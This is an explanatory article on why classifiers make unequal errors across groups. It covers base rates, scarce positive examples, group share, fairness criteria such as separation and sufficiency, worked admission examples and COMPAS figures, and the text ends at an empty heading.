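# Base rates, scarce positive examples and group representation as causes of unequal classifier errors

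## Groups, base rates and the ways a classifier can err

A classifier is a rule that assigns cases to classes using recorded facts about them. Lenders use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, universities to choose students, employers to screen résumés, and courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Most such rules now come from machine learning, in which a computer derives the rule from past cases instead of a person writing it. The rule can make more mistakes about one group of people than about another, even if nobody intended the difference and the rule did not use group membership.

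Some unequal errors come from faults in the records. Arrest records, for example, reflect whom the police choose to stop as well as who commits crimes. But Morgenstern and Roth (2021) point out in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation* that errors can be unequal even when the records are correct, because the groups can still differ statistically. Three such differences recur in the literature. The groups may differ in their base rate, the share of members for whom the desirable outcome occurs. One group may supply few examples of that outcome, or one group may be a small part of the data.

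A model without the group label can still give groups different predictions, because other variables can stand in for the label, as a postcode does for race in a segregated city. The course book *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, from Stanford's MS&E 125, illustrates this with 5,000 simulated people. A model that used only a postcode-like variable predicted average success rates 14.7 percentage points apart for the two groups, compared with 10.5 points for a model that also had the group label. The model with the label also had a direct measure of each person's ability to repay, so the missing label may not be the only cause of the wider gap.

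The argument about small groups goes back to *How big data is unfair* (2014), an essay in which the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argued against the belief that machine learning is fair by default. He repeated it with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan in *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023). In *Algorithmic Fairness*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes their book as the first dedicated textbook on the subject. Two of its chapters, *Introduction* and *Classification*, set out much of the field's vocabulary. Morgenstern and Roth formally define the base rate in their chapter for a volume on market design. Roth also wrote *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019) with Michael Kearns for general readers. In a talk of the same title, Kearns (2019) said that earlier popular books had described the harms well but offered few technical remedies.

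### From past cases to decisions

Kearns explains the procedure with loans. A lender gathers its past loans and, for each one, records everything it knew about the borrower (X) and whether the borrower repaid (Y). Each pair is a training example, and together they make up the training data. A learning algorithm then searches a large family of possible rules for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on these data. A mistake is either refusing someone who would have repaid or lending to someone who does not repay. The designer understands every step of this search but has to run the resulting rule and count its mistakes to find out whether it turns away creditworthy Black applicants more often than creditworthy white ones.

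Most classifiers compute a score that ranks cases by how likely they are to turn out well, then accept every case whose score is above a threshold. The textbook's *Introduction* gives a simplified example in which a hiring committee predicts job performance from college grades and an interview mark, and hires everyone whose predicted performance is above a threshold.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the score is a calibrated probability and both kinds are equally bad, the best threshold is one half, which gives the fewest errors. In their credit example, Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. It can expect to profit only from applicants whose chance of repaying exceeds six in seven, or about 86 per cent.

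### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people apply for places on a course, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Each applicant has either a strong file or a weak one. In both groups, applicants with a strong file have an 80 per cent chance of success and those with a weak file have a 5 per cent chance. However, 60 per cent of group A have a strong file, compared with 20 per cent of group B. The table shows how many applicants would succeed or fail if they all got a place.

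| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Strong files | 4,800 | 400 | 5,200 |
| Strong file, succeeds | 3,840 | 320 | 4,160 |
| Strong file, fails | 960 | 80 | 1,040 |
| Weak files | 3,200 | 1,600 | 4,800 |
| Weak file, succeeds | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Weak file, fails | 3,040 | 1,520 | 4,560 |
| All who succeed (positives) | 4,000 | 400 | 4,400 |
| All who fail (negatives) | 4,000 | 1,600 | 5,600 |
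| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 44% |

A positive is a case with the desirable outcome, here an applicant who would succeed. All other cases are negatives. A group's base rate is its number of positives divided by its number of members, which is 4,000 out of 8,000 for group A and 400 out of 2,000 for group B. Applicants with the same kind of file are equally likely to succeed in either group, so the gap in base rates comes entirely from the mix of files. If s is the share of a group's members with strong files, the group's base rate is 0.05 + 0.75 × s, which gives 50 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B.

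The natural score in this example is the applicant's chance of success, which is 0.8 with a strong file and 0.05 with a weak one. Any threshold between the two means that applicants with strong files are admitted and the rest are rejected. Knowing an applicant's group as well as the file would not improve the prediction.

### Base rate, number of positives and group share

Group B is at a disadvantage in all three respects. It makes up 20 per cent of all applicants (its group share), and 20 per cent of its own members are positives (its base rate). It has only 400 positives, a tenth as many as group A.

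To keep these apart it helps to sort the data by group and outcome together, as Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) do in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*. This gives four group-label cells: A+ and A− for the positives and negatives of group A, B+ and B− for those of group B. In the example they hold 40, 40, 4 and 16 per cent of the applicants. The size of the B+ cell is a product:

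B+ as a share of all data = group share × base rate = 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

Dividing by the overall base rate gives group B's share of all positives:

0.04 ÷ 0.44 = 0.09, or 9 per cent

A small B+ cell can therefore result from a small group, a low base rate or both, and we cannot tell which from its size alone. The next table keeps group A the same and replaces B with other groups.

| Second group, alongside A's 8,000 | Positives | Negatives | Group share | Share of all positives |
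|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 people, base rate 20% (group B) | 400 | 1,600 | 20% | 9% |
| 500 people, base rate 80% | 400 | 100 | 6% | 9% |
| 2,000 people, base rate 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 8,000 people, base rate 20% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 50% | 29% |

The group of 500 has the same number of positives as group B and the same share of all positives, but its base rate is far above group A's and it has few negatives. A learning algorithm would have 400 examples of success from this group and only 100 of failure, so its position differs from B's even though both have 400 positives. The group of 2,000 with a base rate of 50 per cent is distinctive only in being small, since its share of the positives equals its share of the applicants. The group of 8,000 has B's low base rate but four times B's positives.

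Collecting more data from the same population increases the number of positives but doesn't change the proportions. If the organisers collected a hundred times as many applications, group B would have 40,000 positives, which is plenty for most purposes, but its base rate would still be 20 per cent and its positives would still be 4 per cent of the data.

Ma and colleagues distinguish two causes, prevalence imbalance (unequal base rates) and group-size imbalance (unequal group sizes), and treat a scarce B+ cell as part of the first. They remove prevalence imbalance by adding positives from group B until its base rate matches group A's. In the example, that would take 1,200 extra successful applicants, giving B 1,600 positives and 1,600 negatives. It would also quadruple B's positives and raise its share of the data from 20 to 29 per cent. If a classifier then treated group B better, we could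 not tell from the improvement alone which of the three changes had produced it.

### Counting the errors

Every decision about an applicant has one of four outcomes. The classifier can accept a positive (a true positive, TP) or a negative (a false positive, FP), or reject a positive (a false negative, FN) or a negative (a true negative, TN). The usual measures are fractions calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

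| Measure | Meaning | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of positives whom the classifier accepts | TP ÷ (TP + FN) |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of positives whom it rejects | 1 − TPR |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of negatives whom it accepts | FP ÷ (FP + TN) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of accepted cases that are positive | TP ÷ (TP + FP) |
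| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of rejected cases that are negative | TN ÷ (TN + FN) |

People often confuse the true positive rate with the positive predictive value, which has the same numerator. The true positive rate matters to a capable applicant who wants to know their chance of getting in, while the positive predictive value matters to an organiser who wants to know what share of those admitted will succeed.

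A University of Washington lesson based on Kearns and Roth's book uses an example of 24 college applicants, 16 "circles" and 8 "squares", each with a test score. The positives are the 9 circles and 5 squares who were admitted after a fuller review of the applications. The most accurate single threshold on the test score classifies 17 of the 24 applicants correctly. It accepts 8 positives and 1 negative, so the true positive rate is 8 out of 14, the false positive rate is 1 out of 10 and the positive predictive value is 8 out of 9.

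The threshold accepts 8 of the 9 positive circles but none of the 5 positive squares, a difference the overall figures don't show. Squares tend to have lower test scores in this example, and they make up only a third of the applicants, so they have less influence on where the most accurate threshold falls. A low base rate cannot be the reason, because the squares' base rate is slightly higher than the circles', at 63 per cent against 56.

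### Three criteria of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical criteria of fairness, and Barocas and colleagues reduce them to three basic ones. In the formulas, Y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, Ŷ is 1 when the classifier accepts the case, R is the score and G is the group. P(A | B) is the probability of A among cases where B is true.

Independence requires that the classifier accept the same share of each group:

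P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Independence is also called demographic parity or statistical parity. Its formula does not include the outcome Y, so the criterion does not depend on who would succeed. In the worked example, admitting all the strong files violates independence because it accepts 60 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

Separation requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

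P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced this criterion as equalized odds, and Morgenstern and Roth call it error rate balance. The paper also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the condition for y = 1. In lending, people who would repay a loan must then have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, but the rule doesn't restrict how the classifier treats those who would default. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates, which is 89 percentage points in the example of the circles and squares.

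Sufficiency requires that a given score imply the same chance of a positive outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B), for every score r

For a yes-or-no decision, the same condition means that positive and negative predictive values are each equal across groups, which Morgenstern and Roth call informational balance. T. Anne Cleary, who studied the fairness of the SAT, used a related test in the 1960s, which required that knowing a candidate's group should not improve a prediction already based on the score.

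Calibration by group is sufficiency with honest numbers. Of the people in each group who score 0.8, 80 per cent must be positive:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and every group g

Sufficiency and calibration by group are nearly the same condition. Barocas and colleagues prove that any score that satisfies sufficiency can be made calibrated by group by relabelling its values. The score in the worked example is calibrated by construction, but its decisions do not satisfy separation because the base rates are unequal.

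The textbook correctly states that calibration is typically lost when a score with many values becomes a yes-or-no decision. The Stanford MS&E 125 course book, by contrast, wrongly states that a score calibrated within groups has equal positive predictive values across groups at every threshold. If the threshold in the worked example is lowered until even the weak files are accepted, everyone is accepted and the positive predictive value equals the base rate. That is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B, although the score is still calibrated within each group.

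### Which outcome counts as positive

All these definitions call the desirable outcome positive. Studies of crime, loan default and disease usually call the bad event positive, because that is the event they try to detect. This choice changes whom a false positive harms. Morgenstern and Roth explain that when a decision gives people something good, such as a job, a false negative harms the qualified applicant who is rejected, whereas when it imposes something bad, such as imprisonment, a false positive harms the person who gets it without cause.

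The Stanford MS&E 125 chapter uses records of 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where judges use a risk score called COMPAS in setting bail. The chapter defines a positive as a new arrest within two years and treats a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of a new arrest. To convert its figures, we can treat a defendant with no new arrest as a positive and a low-risk label as acceptance. False positives then become false negatives and vice versa, but the error percentages stay the same.

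| Share of defendants | Name when a new arrest is positive | Name when no new arrest is positive | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new arrest, share with a high-risk label | False positive rate | False negative rate | 42.3% | 22.0% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share with a low-risk label | False negative rate | False positive rate | 28.5% | 49.6% |
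| Of those with a high-risk label, share with a new arrest | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | 65.0% | 59.5% |

Switching which outcome counts as positive changes each base rate to 100 per cent minus the old figure. Black defendants have the higher base rate when the positive outcome is a new arrest (52.3 per cent against 39.1) and the lower one when it is no new arrest (47.7 per cent against 60.9). Readers therefore can't interpret a statement such as "the group with the lower base rate has the higher false negative rate" unless they know which outcome the writer counted as positive.

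Even specialists sometimes mix up the positive and negative outcomes. Hardt and colleagues treat repayment as the positive outcome (Y = 1) when they define equal opportunity, but elsewhere in the same paper they give "default on loan" as an example of Y. The credit case study in *Classification* describes the false positive rate as the rate of negative predictions among people who performed well. By the textbook's own earlier definition, that is the false negative rate.

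## Why different base rates lead to different error rates

Scarce data can make a classifier err more often about one group than another. To isolate the effect of base rates, suppose the organisers of the course in the worked example have unlimited data. They know the true chance of success with each kind of file (80 per cent if it is strong, 5 per cent if it is weak), and their records of who succeeds are correct. Any remaining errors occur because the files don't fully determine who will succeed, so no learning algorithm using the same files could remove them.

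### The best possible rule

If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best rule is to accept an applicant with file x when success is more likely than failure:

P(Y = 1 | X = x) > 1/2

*Classification* states this as a basic fact of decision theory. If an applicant has probability p of success, accepting them is a mistake with probability 1 − p and rejecting them is a mistake with probability p. Accepting is therefore less likely to be a mistake whenever p is above one half. For every file, the rule picks the decision that is less likely to be wrong, so no other rule based on the same files makes fewer errors on average. Statisticians call it the Bayes optimal classifier. In the worked example, it admits everyone with a strong file and rejects everyone with a weak one, whatever their group.

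| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 60% (4,800 of 8,000) | 20% (400 of 2,000) |
| True positive rate | 96% (3,840 of 4,000) | 80% (320 of 400) |
| False negative rate | 4% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 24% (960 of 4,000) | 5% (80 of 1,600) |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy (share of correct decisions) | 86% | 92% |

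A qualified member of group B is five times as likely to be rejected as a qualified member of group A. An unqualified member of group A is nearly five times as likely to get a place as an unqualified member of group B. Yet the rule is more accurate for group B, because it classifies 95 per cent of weak files correctly but only 80 per cent of strong ones, and most of group B's files are weak. An auditor who compared only accuracy would therefore miss group B's disadvantage.

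The factor of five comes from a short calculation:

False negative rate = (1 − NPV) × share rejected ÷ base rate

In both groups, 5 per cent of the rejected applicants would have succeeded. But the rule rejects 80 per cent of group B and 40 per cent of group A, so group B loses twice as many positives per member. Positives are also 2.5 times rarer in group B, so its false negative rate, the share of positives that are rejected, is five times as high (2 × 2.5). These rates don't depend on the size of either group.

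The gap grows as the base rate falls. If only 5 per cent of group B had strong files, its base rate would be about 9 per cent and its true positive rate 46 per cent, so the rule would reject more than half of the group's qualified members. Its accuracy for the group would nevertheless rise to 94 per cent.

### Different distributions around one threshold

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains such gaps using each group's risk distribution, which is the share of its members at each probability of the outcome. In the worked example, 60 per cent of group A have a probability of 0.8 and 40 per cent have a probability of 0.05, while the shares in group B are 20 and 80 per cent. The average of the distribution is the base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different distributions, whichever facts the classifier uses. We can calculate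 all of a group's error rates from its distribution and the threshold.

The pattern can also occur with scores that take more than two values. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) constructs a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. At any shared threshold, the classifier wrongly labels a larger share of negatives as positive in the 50 per cent group than in the 30 per cent group, and it misses a smaller share of positives.

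Economists and statisticians call this difficulty infra-marginality. To find out whether a decision-maker applies a double standard, we would look at the people who only just passed or only just failed and check whether the bar was the same for both groups. Error rates instead average over everyone on one side of the bar, including people far from it. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, credit Ayres (2002) with the first detailed discussion and give an example from policing. Suppose white drivers have either a 1 per cent or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent, so their searches succeed 75 per cent of the time for white drivers and 50 per cent of the time for Black drivers. It looks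 as if officers set a lower bar for searching Black drivers, even though they used the same bar for both groups.

Search and success rates can even suggest discrimination against the wrong group. In another of their examples, police search 71 per cent of red drivers and 64 per cent of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39 and 44 per cent of those searches. These rates could arise if officers search red drivers at a 30 per cent suspicion and blue drivers at 35 per cent. They could equally arise if the threshold is 30 per cent for red drivers and 25 per cent for blue drivers, which would discriminate against the blue group. The comparison of success rates, known as the outcome test, goes back to the economist Gary Becker and remains popular. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) notes several attempts to strengthen its basis.

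A group can have a higher false positive rate even when the classifier predicts its outcomes about as well as another group's. Corbett-Davies and Goel found this among the Broward County defendants, treating a new arrest for a violent offence as the positive outcome. The rate of such arrests was 21 per cent for Black defendants and 12 per cent for white defendants. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Black defendants nevertheless had a much higher false positive rate at a common threshold. When Corbett-Davies and Goel made the Black defendants' scores less informative, the false positive rates became equal only once the AUC for those scores had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

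They conclude that error rates reflect the shapes of the distributions more than the quality of the decisions. They are right that a gap in error rates does not always mean a double standard. But the shape of a distribution also depends on which facts the decision-maker chose to collect, as their example of redlining shows. A bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood can apply one threshold to everybody and still turn away creditworthy people who live in poor areas. In the worked example, the only reason the 80 qualified members of group B with weak files can't be told apart from the 1,520 who would fail is that the files contain nothing that separates them.

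### A counterexample

Unequal base rates do not always produce unequal error rates. With the same groups and base rates, for example, the error rates could be equal if 90 per cent of the positives and 20 per cent of the negatives in each group had strong files.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives with strong files | 3,600 of 4,000 | 360 of 400 |
| Negatives with strong files | 800 of 4,000 | 320 of 1,600 |
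| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 82% (3,600 of 4,400) | 53% (360 of 680) |

People with strong files in either group are still more likely to succeed than fail, so the best rule again admits all of them. The two groups now have equal error rates, although their base rates are still 50 and 20 per cent. They differ instead in positive predictive value, and nearly half of the people admitted from group B will fail.

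In the original example, the groups have the same chance of success given the file, while in the counterexample they have the same distribution of files given success or failure. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) call the first situation covariate shift and the second label shift, and work out what each implies for the best possible score.

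| What the groups share | Best score without the group label | Best score with the group label |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success given the file | Sufficiency holds, separation generally fails | Sufficiency holds, separation generally fails |
| Distribution of files given the outcome | Separation holds, sufficiency generally fails | Sufficiency holds, separation generally fails |

Which situation is more plausible depends partly on whether the recorded facts cause the outcome or the outcome causes them, though real data may fit neither pattern. If the facts cause the outcome, as training might cause success in a job, the chance of success given those facts may well be the same in each group. If the outcome causes the facts, as a disease causes symptoms, it is more natural to expect the disease to produce the same symptoms in each group, however common it is there.

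The group label matters in the counterexample because a strong file is weaker evidence of success in a group where success is rare. A formula in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) makes this visible. The best rule that knows the group accepts a file when

P(x | Y = 1, g) ÷ P(x | Y = 0, g) > P(Y = 0 | g) ÷ P(Y = 1 | g)

The left side measures how strongly the file points to success, and for a strong file it is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 in both groups. The right side is the odds against success before anyone reads the file, which are 1 in group A and 4 in group B. Strong files from group B therefore only just pass. If group B's base rate fell below about 18 per cent, the odds against success would exceed 4.5 and the rule would reject the whole group, including its qualified members. A rule that didn't use the group label would still admit group B's strong files and keep the error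 rates equal, but most of those it admitted from group B would fail.

Pfohl and colleagues also propose a way to check which differences explain a gap. In the original example, we can reweight group A so that only 20 per cent of its members have strong files, as in group B. Its true positive rate then falls to 80 per cent and its false positive rate to 5 per cent. These match group B's rates, so the mix of files accounts for the whole gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a very poor model would also pass this check if it ignored the group label, because it would treat identical files the same way even if its predictions were inaccurate.

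### Why ordinary training tends towards calibration

In the original example, the best score meant the same thing in both groups, even though nobody had required this. *Classification* shows that this holds generally. Suppose the score is r(x), the true chance of success for people with file x. Then 80 per cent of the people who score 0.8 succeed, and the same is true within any group that we can identify from the files. Training an algorithm to predict well moves its score towards r(x), so the score also tends to approach calibration by group.

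The textbook tests this with a random forest, a standard model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, trained to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. Without any correction, the scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, give the conditions under which this should happen. They compare a model's average error with that of the best score that uses both the files and the group label, and call the difference the excess risk. The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the actual success rate among people of the same group with the same score. For squared error, they prove that

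calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess risk)

An excess risk of 0.0001 thus guarantees an average gap of at most 4 percentage points. Getting the excess risk that low requires a rich enough family of models, enough training examples, and available facts that approximately reveal group membership, at least where it matters for the prediction. The guarantee for a single group is weaker if the group is small. The same excess risk allows a gap of up to 4.5 points for a group that makes up a fifth of the population, and up to 20 points for one that makes up a hundredth.

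More data does not do the same for separation. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions, a simple kind of scoring model, on census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. As they added training examples, the departures from sufficiency shrank, but the departures from separation did not. They also prove a lower bound for the best score's separation gap, which is the average distance between the mean score of people with a given group and outcome and the mean score of everyone with that outcome:

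separation gap ≥ unexplained share of the variation in outcomes × average difference in base rates

In the worked example, the files leave 43 per cent of the variation in outcomes unexplained. On average, the base rate of an applicant's group differs from the overall rate of 44 per cent by 9.6 points. Multiplying 43 per cent by 9.6 points gives 4.1 points, which is also the actual separation gap. The gap would be zero if the files predicted success perfectly or if the base rates were equal.

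Calibration by group fails when group membership affects the chance of success and the model cannot detect it. In the counterexample, a score without the group label gives every strong file a 78 per cent chance of success, which is the rate for both groups together. The true rates are 82 per cent for group A and 53 per cent for group B. The COMPAS score, which does not take gender into account, has a similar problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that among Broward County defendants who scored seven out of ten, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five.

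The failures can be small in practice. Liu and colleagues' income model was only slightly less calibrated without gender or race as inputs. Pfohl and colleagues found mostly minor miscalibration in two census tasks when they left out race and ethnicity. Sufficiency still failed for nearly all groups in predicting enrolment in public health insurance, and for the group labelled "Other" in predicting income. Training a separate model for each group restored sufficiency for "Other", but adding race and ethnicity as an input did not. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group's small share of the data may be the reason.

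A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be poor. Suppose the base rate is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. A score that gave everyone their group's base rate would be perfectly calibrated by group, even though it used no other information about them. With a threshold of 40 per cent, it would admit everyone in group A and no one in group B.

### What an equal true positive rate requires

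In *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, Reich (2021) asks what would have to change for qualified people in two groups to have the same chance of acceptance. Her first example is a lender that predicts whether people will pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. She trained a model on US census survey data, using only total assets, total debt and monthly income. About 93 per cent of people with more than a high school education paid their bills, compared with 89 per cent of the rest. This modest difference was enough to give the more educated group higher true and false positive rates at every threshold, although education was not an input to the model.

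Her explanation is that uncertainty pulls scores towards the group average. Let a be a person's true ability to repay, μ the average ability in their group, and γ the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. In her model, which assumes bell-shaped distributions, the expected score of a person with ability a is

(1 − γ) × μ + γ × a

If two groups have average abilities of 0 and −1, and the score captures half of the variation in ability within each group, a person with ability 1 can expect a score of 0.5 in the first group and 0 in the second. Equally able people can therefore expect different scores depending on their group, even though the lender treats everyone with the same score the same way.

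Reich then proves a theorem that doesn't depend on this model. If predictions are imperfect and base rates differ, the group with the lower base rate can have a true positive rate at least as high as the other group's only if at least one of two conditions holds:

- The group is over-represented among acceptances, meaning that its share of the people accepted is larger than its share of the positives.
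- Decisions about the group are more informative, meaning that its negative predictive value is higher than the other group's and its positive predictive value is at least as high.

The core of the proof is an identity:

True positive rate = PPV × share accepted ÷ base rate

For group A this gives 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 0.96, and for group B 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 0.80. Because the predictive values are equal, group B could match group A's true positive rate only if the rule accepted as many members per positive in group B as in group A. It accepts fewer, so group B supplies 9.1 per cent of the positives but only 7.7 per cent of the acceptances. In the counterexample, group B supplies 13.4 per cent of the acceptances, and this over-representation makes the equal true positive rates possible. The conditions are necessary for equality but don't guarantee it. Reich also shows that the group must be over-represented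 to match or exceed the other on both the true and the false positive rate.

### Affirmative information

Over-representation usually means a lower threshold for the group, as in traditional affirmative action. Reich proposes instead to satisfy the other condition by collecting more facts about the group with the lower base rate, a policy she calls "affirmative information". The threshold stays the same for everyone, and the extra facts help find qualified people who can't be identified from the existing information.

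Suppose the course organisers interview the 1,600 members of group B who have weak files. Of the 80 who would succeed, 64 pass the interview, and so do 16 of the 1,520 who would fail. Those who pass have an 80 per cent chance of success, so the best rule now admits them.

| Group B | File only | File and interview |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 480 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 96% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 6% |
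| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 99% |

Group B's true positive rate now equals group A's, and the organisers have not lowered the standard for acceptance. Group B's share of the acceptances exactly matches its share of the positives, so the whole improvement comes from better information. But this requires a very accurate interview, which finds four in five of the hidden positives and passes only about one in a hundred of the others.

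Reich tested affirmative information on her survey data by giving the model many more facts about the less educated group, including food security, family structure and use of social programmes. The model's mean squared error for that group fell from 0.098 to 0.092. The group's true positive rate rose at many thresholds, but by less than under affirmative action, which lowered the group's threshold until the two groups' rates matched. When she let a profit-seeking lender choose new thresholds in response, affirmative information raised the less educated group's rate more than affirmative action did, except where bad loans cost the lender relatively little. It left the more educated group's rate almost unchanged. The simulation used answers that the survey had already collected, whereas a real lender would have to pay for the data and ask poorer applicants intrusive questions that others could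 skip.

There is more general support for better prediction in an identity from Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. For any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole, a weighted sum of two kinds of unfairness has a fixed total:

miscalibration between groups + imbalance in scores between groups = mean squared error × difference in group share between positives and negatives

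Imbalance means that people with the same outcome get different average scores in different groups. In the worked example, the mean squared error is 0.106, and group A makes up 91 per cent of the positives and 71 per cent of the negatives. The total of imbalance and miscalibration is therefore about 0.021, and it is all imbalance because the score is calibrated by group. In the counterexample, where the score ignores the group, the total is 0.025 and is all miscalibration. Lowering the squared error shrinks the total in both cases, and Elzayn and Goldin observed this on the COMPAS data as they gave their models more features.

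The total can fall even when one of the gaps grows. The interviews in the example close the gap in true positive rates, but the total falls only from 0.0206 to 0.0197. Most of the total comes from the unqualified applicants, whose average scores differ by 17 points between the groups after the interviews, up from 14. This wider gap may not matter to organisers who care only that qualified people get in.

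Reich points out that more information can also work against group B when the admission threshold is low. If the organisers admitted anyone with at least a 4 per cent chance of success, they would accept every applicant, and both groups would have a true positive rate of 100 per cent. After the interviews, the 1,520 members of group B who did not pass would have about a 1 per cent chance of success and lose their places. Sixteen of them would have succeeded, so group B's true positive rate would fall to 96 per cent while group A's stayed at 100 per cent.

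## What happens when one group supplies few positive examples

So far the organisers of the course have known the true chance of success for each kind of file. In practice a learning algorithm has to estimate it from past applicants, and only 4 per cent of those are successful members of group B. This small B+ cell has little influence on where the algorithm draws its boundary, however much data there is. The algorithm also has few examples from which to learn anything distinctive about the cell's members.

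### The weight of a small cell

Learning algorithms usually minimise the average loss over all training examples, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. Sorting the examples by cell shows how much each cell counts:

average loss = 0.40 × loss on A+ + 0.40 × loss on A− + 0.04 × loss on B+ + 0.16 × loss on B−

Suppose a small move of the boundary would reject another 10 per cent of B+, which is 40 people. The move still reduces the total error if it also accepts slightly more than 1 per cent of A+ who would otherwise be rejected. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *BRIDGE the Gap* that the gradient, the signal used to adjust a neural network at each step, is divided among the cells in the same proportions. A rare cell therefore has little effect on training.

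How much harm this does depends on the model. A flexible model can treat each kind of file separately, so its prediction for a member of B+ depends only on people with the same file. A straight-line boundary applies to everyone, and the large cells mostly determine where it runs. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) call this the "tyranny of the majority" in *Proxy Fairness*, and expect it to be worse when the model is less flexible or when no feature distinguishes the groups.

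Even a flexible model can reject a recognisable set of capable people. Suppose 150 members of group B with weak files also have a reference from an evening school, which nobody in group A has, and 60 of the 150 would succeed. Their chance of success is 40 per cent, so the most accurate rule rejects them all and group B's true positive rate stays at 80 per cent. More data would not help the 60. If half of group B would succeed, and its successful and unsuccessful members had the same kinds of file as before, an applicant with a reference would have a 73 per cent chance of success and the most accurate rule would accept them.

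### Noise from few cases

More data corrects errors caused by noise. Among 500 past applicants, we would expect 20 members of B+ and seven or eight people with a reference. If there are seven people with a reference, there is a 29 per cent probability that four or more of them succeeded. A flexible model would then accept everyone with a reference, although most will fail. Chance can also harm the group. If the true chance of success with a reference were 60 per cent, there would be a 29 per cent probability that most of the seven had failed and that the model would wrongly reject people like them.

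Regularisation, the usual defence against noise, penalises a model for giving large weights to its inputs. Gupta and colleagues warn that it can affect rare groups more than common ones. In their example, a model predicts film ratings from the actors who appear. Shrinking the weight of an actor with few films barely reduces overall accuracy, so regularisation shrinks it. Likewise, a model may give little or no weight to a reference that appears in 150 of 10,000 files, even where it is a good indicator.

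### Topping up the missing positives

Ma and colleagues measure how much a low base rate contributes to unequal true positive rates by comparing two populations. One is the real population. The other adds enough genuine B+ cases, drawn from the same distribution, to make the base rates equal (1,200 extra cases in the running example). They find the most accurate rule for each population that doesn't use the group label, then measure both rules' true positive rates in the real population.

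In the example, the odds of success are 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the odds ratio (OR) is 4 and each B+ case has to count four times. The number of negatives does not change. If ω_B is group B's share of the positives with a given file, the odds of success for that file grow by a factor of (1 − ω_B) + OR × ω_B. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for odds, the shift is

log(1 + (OR − 1) × ω_B)

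| | Strong files | Weak files |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 4,160 | 240 |
| Of these, from group B | 320 | 80 |
| ω_B | 8% | 33% |
| Odds multiplied by | 1.23 | 2 |
| Score before topping up | 80% | 5% |
| Score after topping up | 83% | 9.5% |

Topping up raises every score, most of all for weak files, because group B supplies a third of their positives. But no score crosses one half, so no decision changes, and the true positive rate stays at 80 per cent for group B and 96 per cent for group A. The weak files would reach one half only if each B+ case counted 55 times, and the rule would then admit everybody. The scores are also no longer calibrated, because weak files now score 9.5 per cent although only 5 per cent of people with weak files succeed.

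Topping up does make a difference in the variant with references. All 60 positives with a reference belong to group B, so ω_B is 1 and the odds quadruple. The score rises from 40 to 73 per cent, and the rule accepts all 150 people, adding 60 who succeed and 90 who fail. Group B's true positive rate rises from 80 to 95 per cent.

By the same formula, topping up acts like a lower threshold for some files. With an odds ratio of 4 and group A's odds at 1, the new rule accepts a file if its true chance of success is at least 1 ÷ (2 + 3ω_B). This minimum is 50 per cent if all the positives with that file come from group A, and 20 per cent if they all come from group B.

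### A lower bound on the gap

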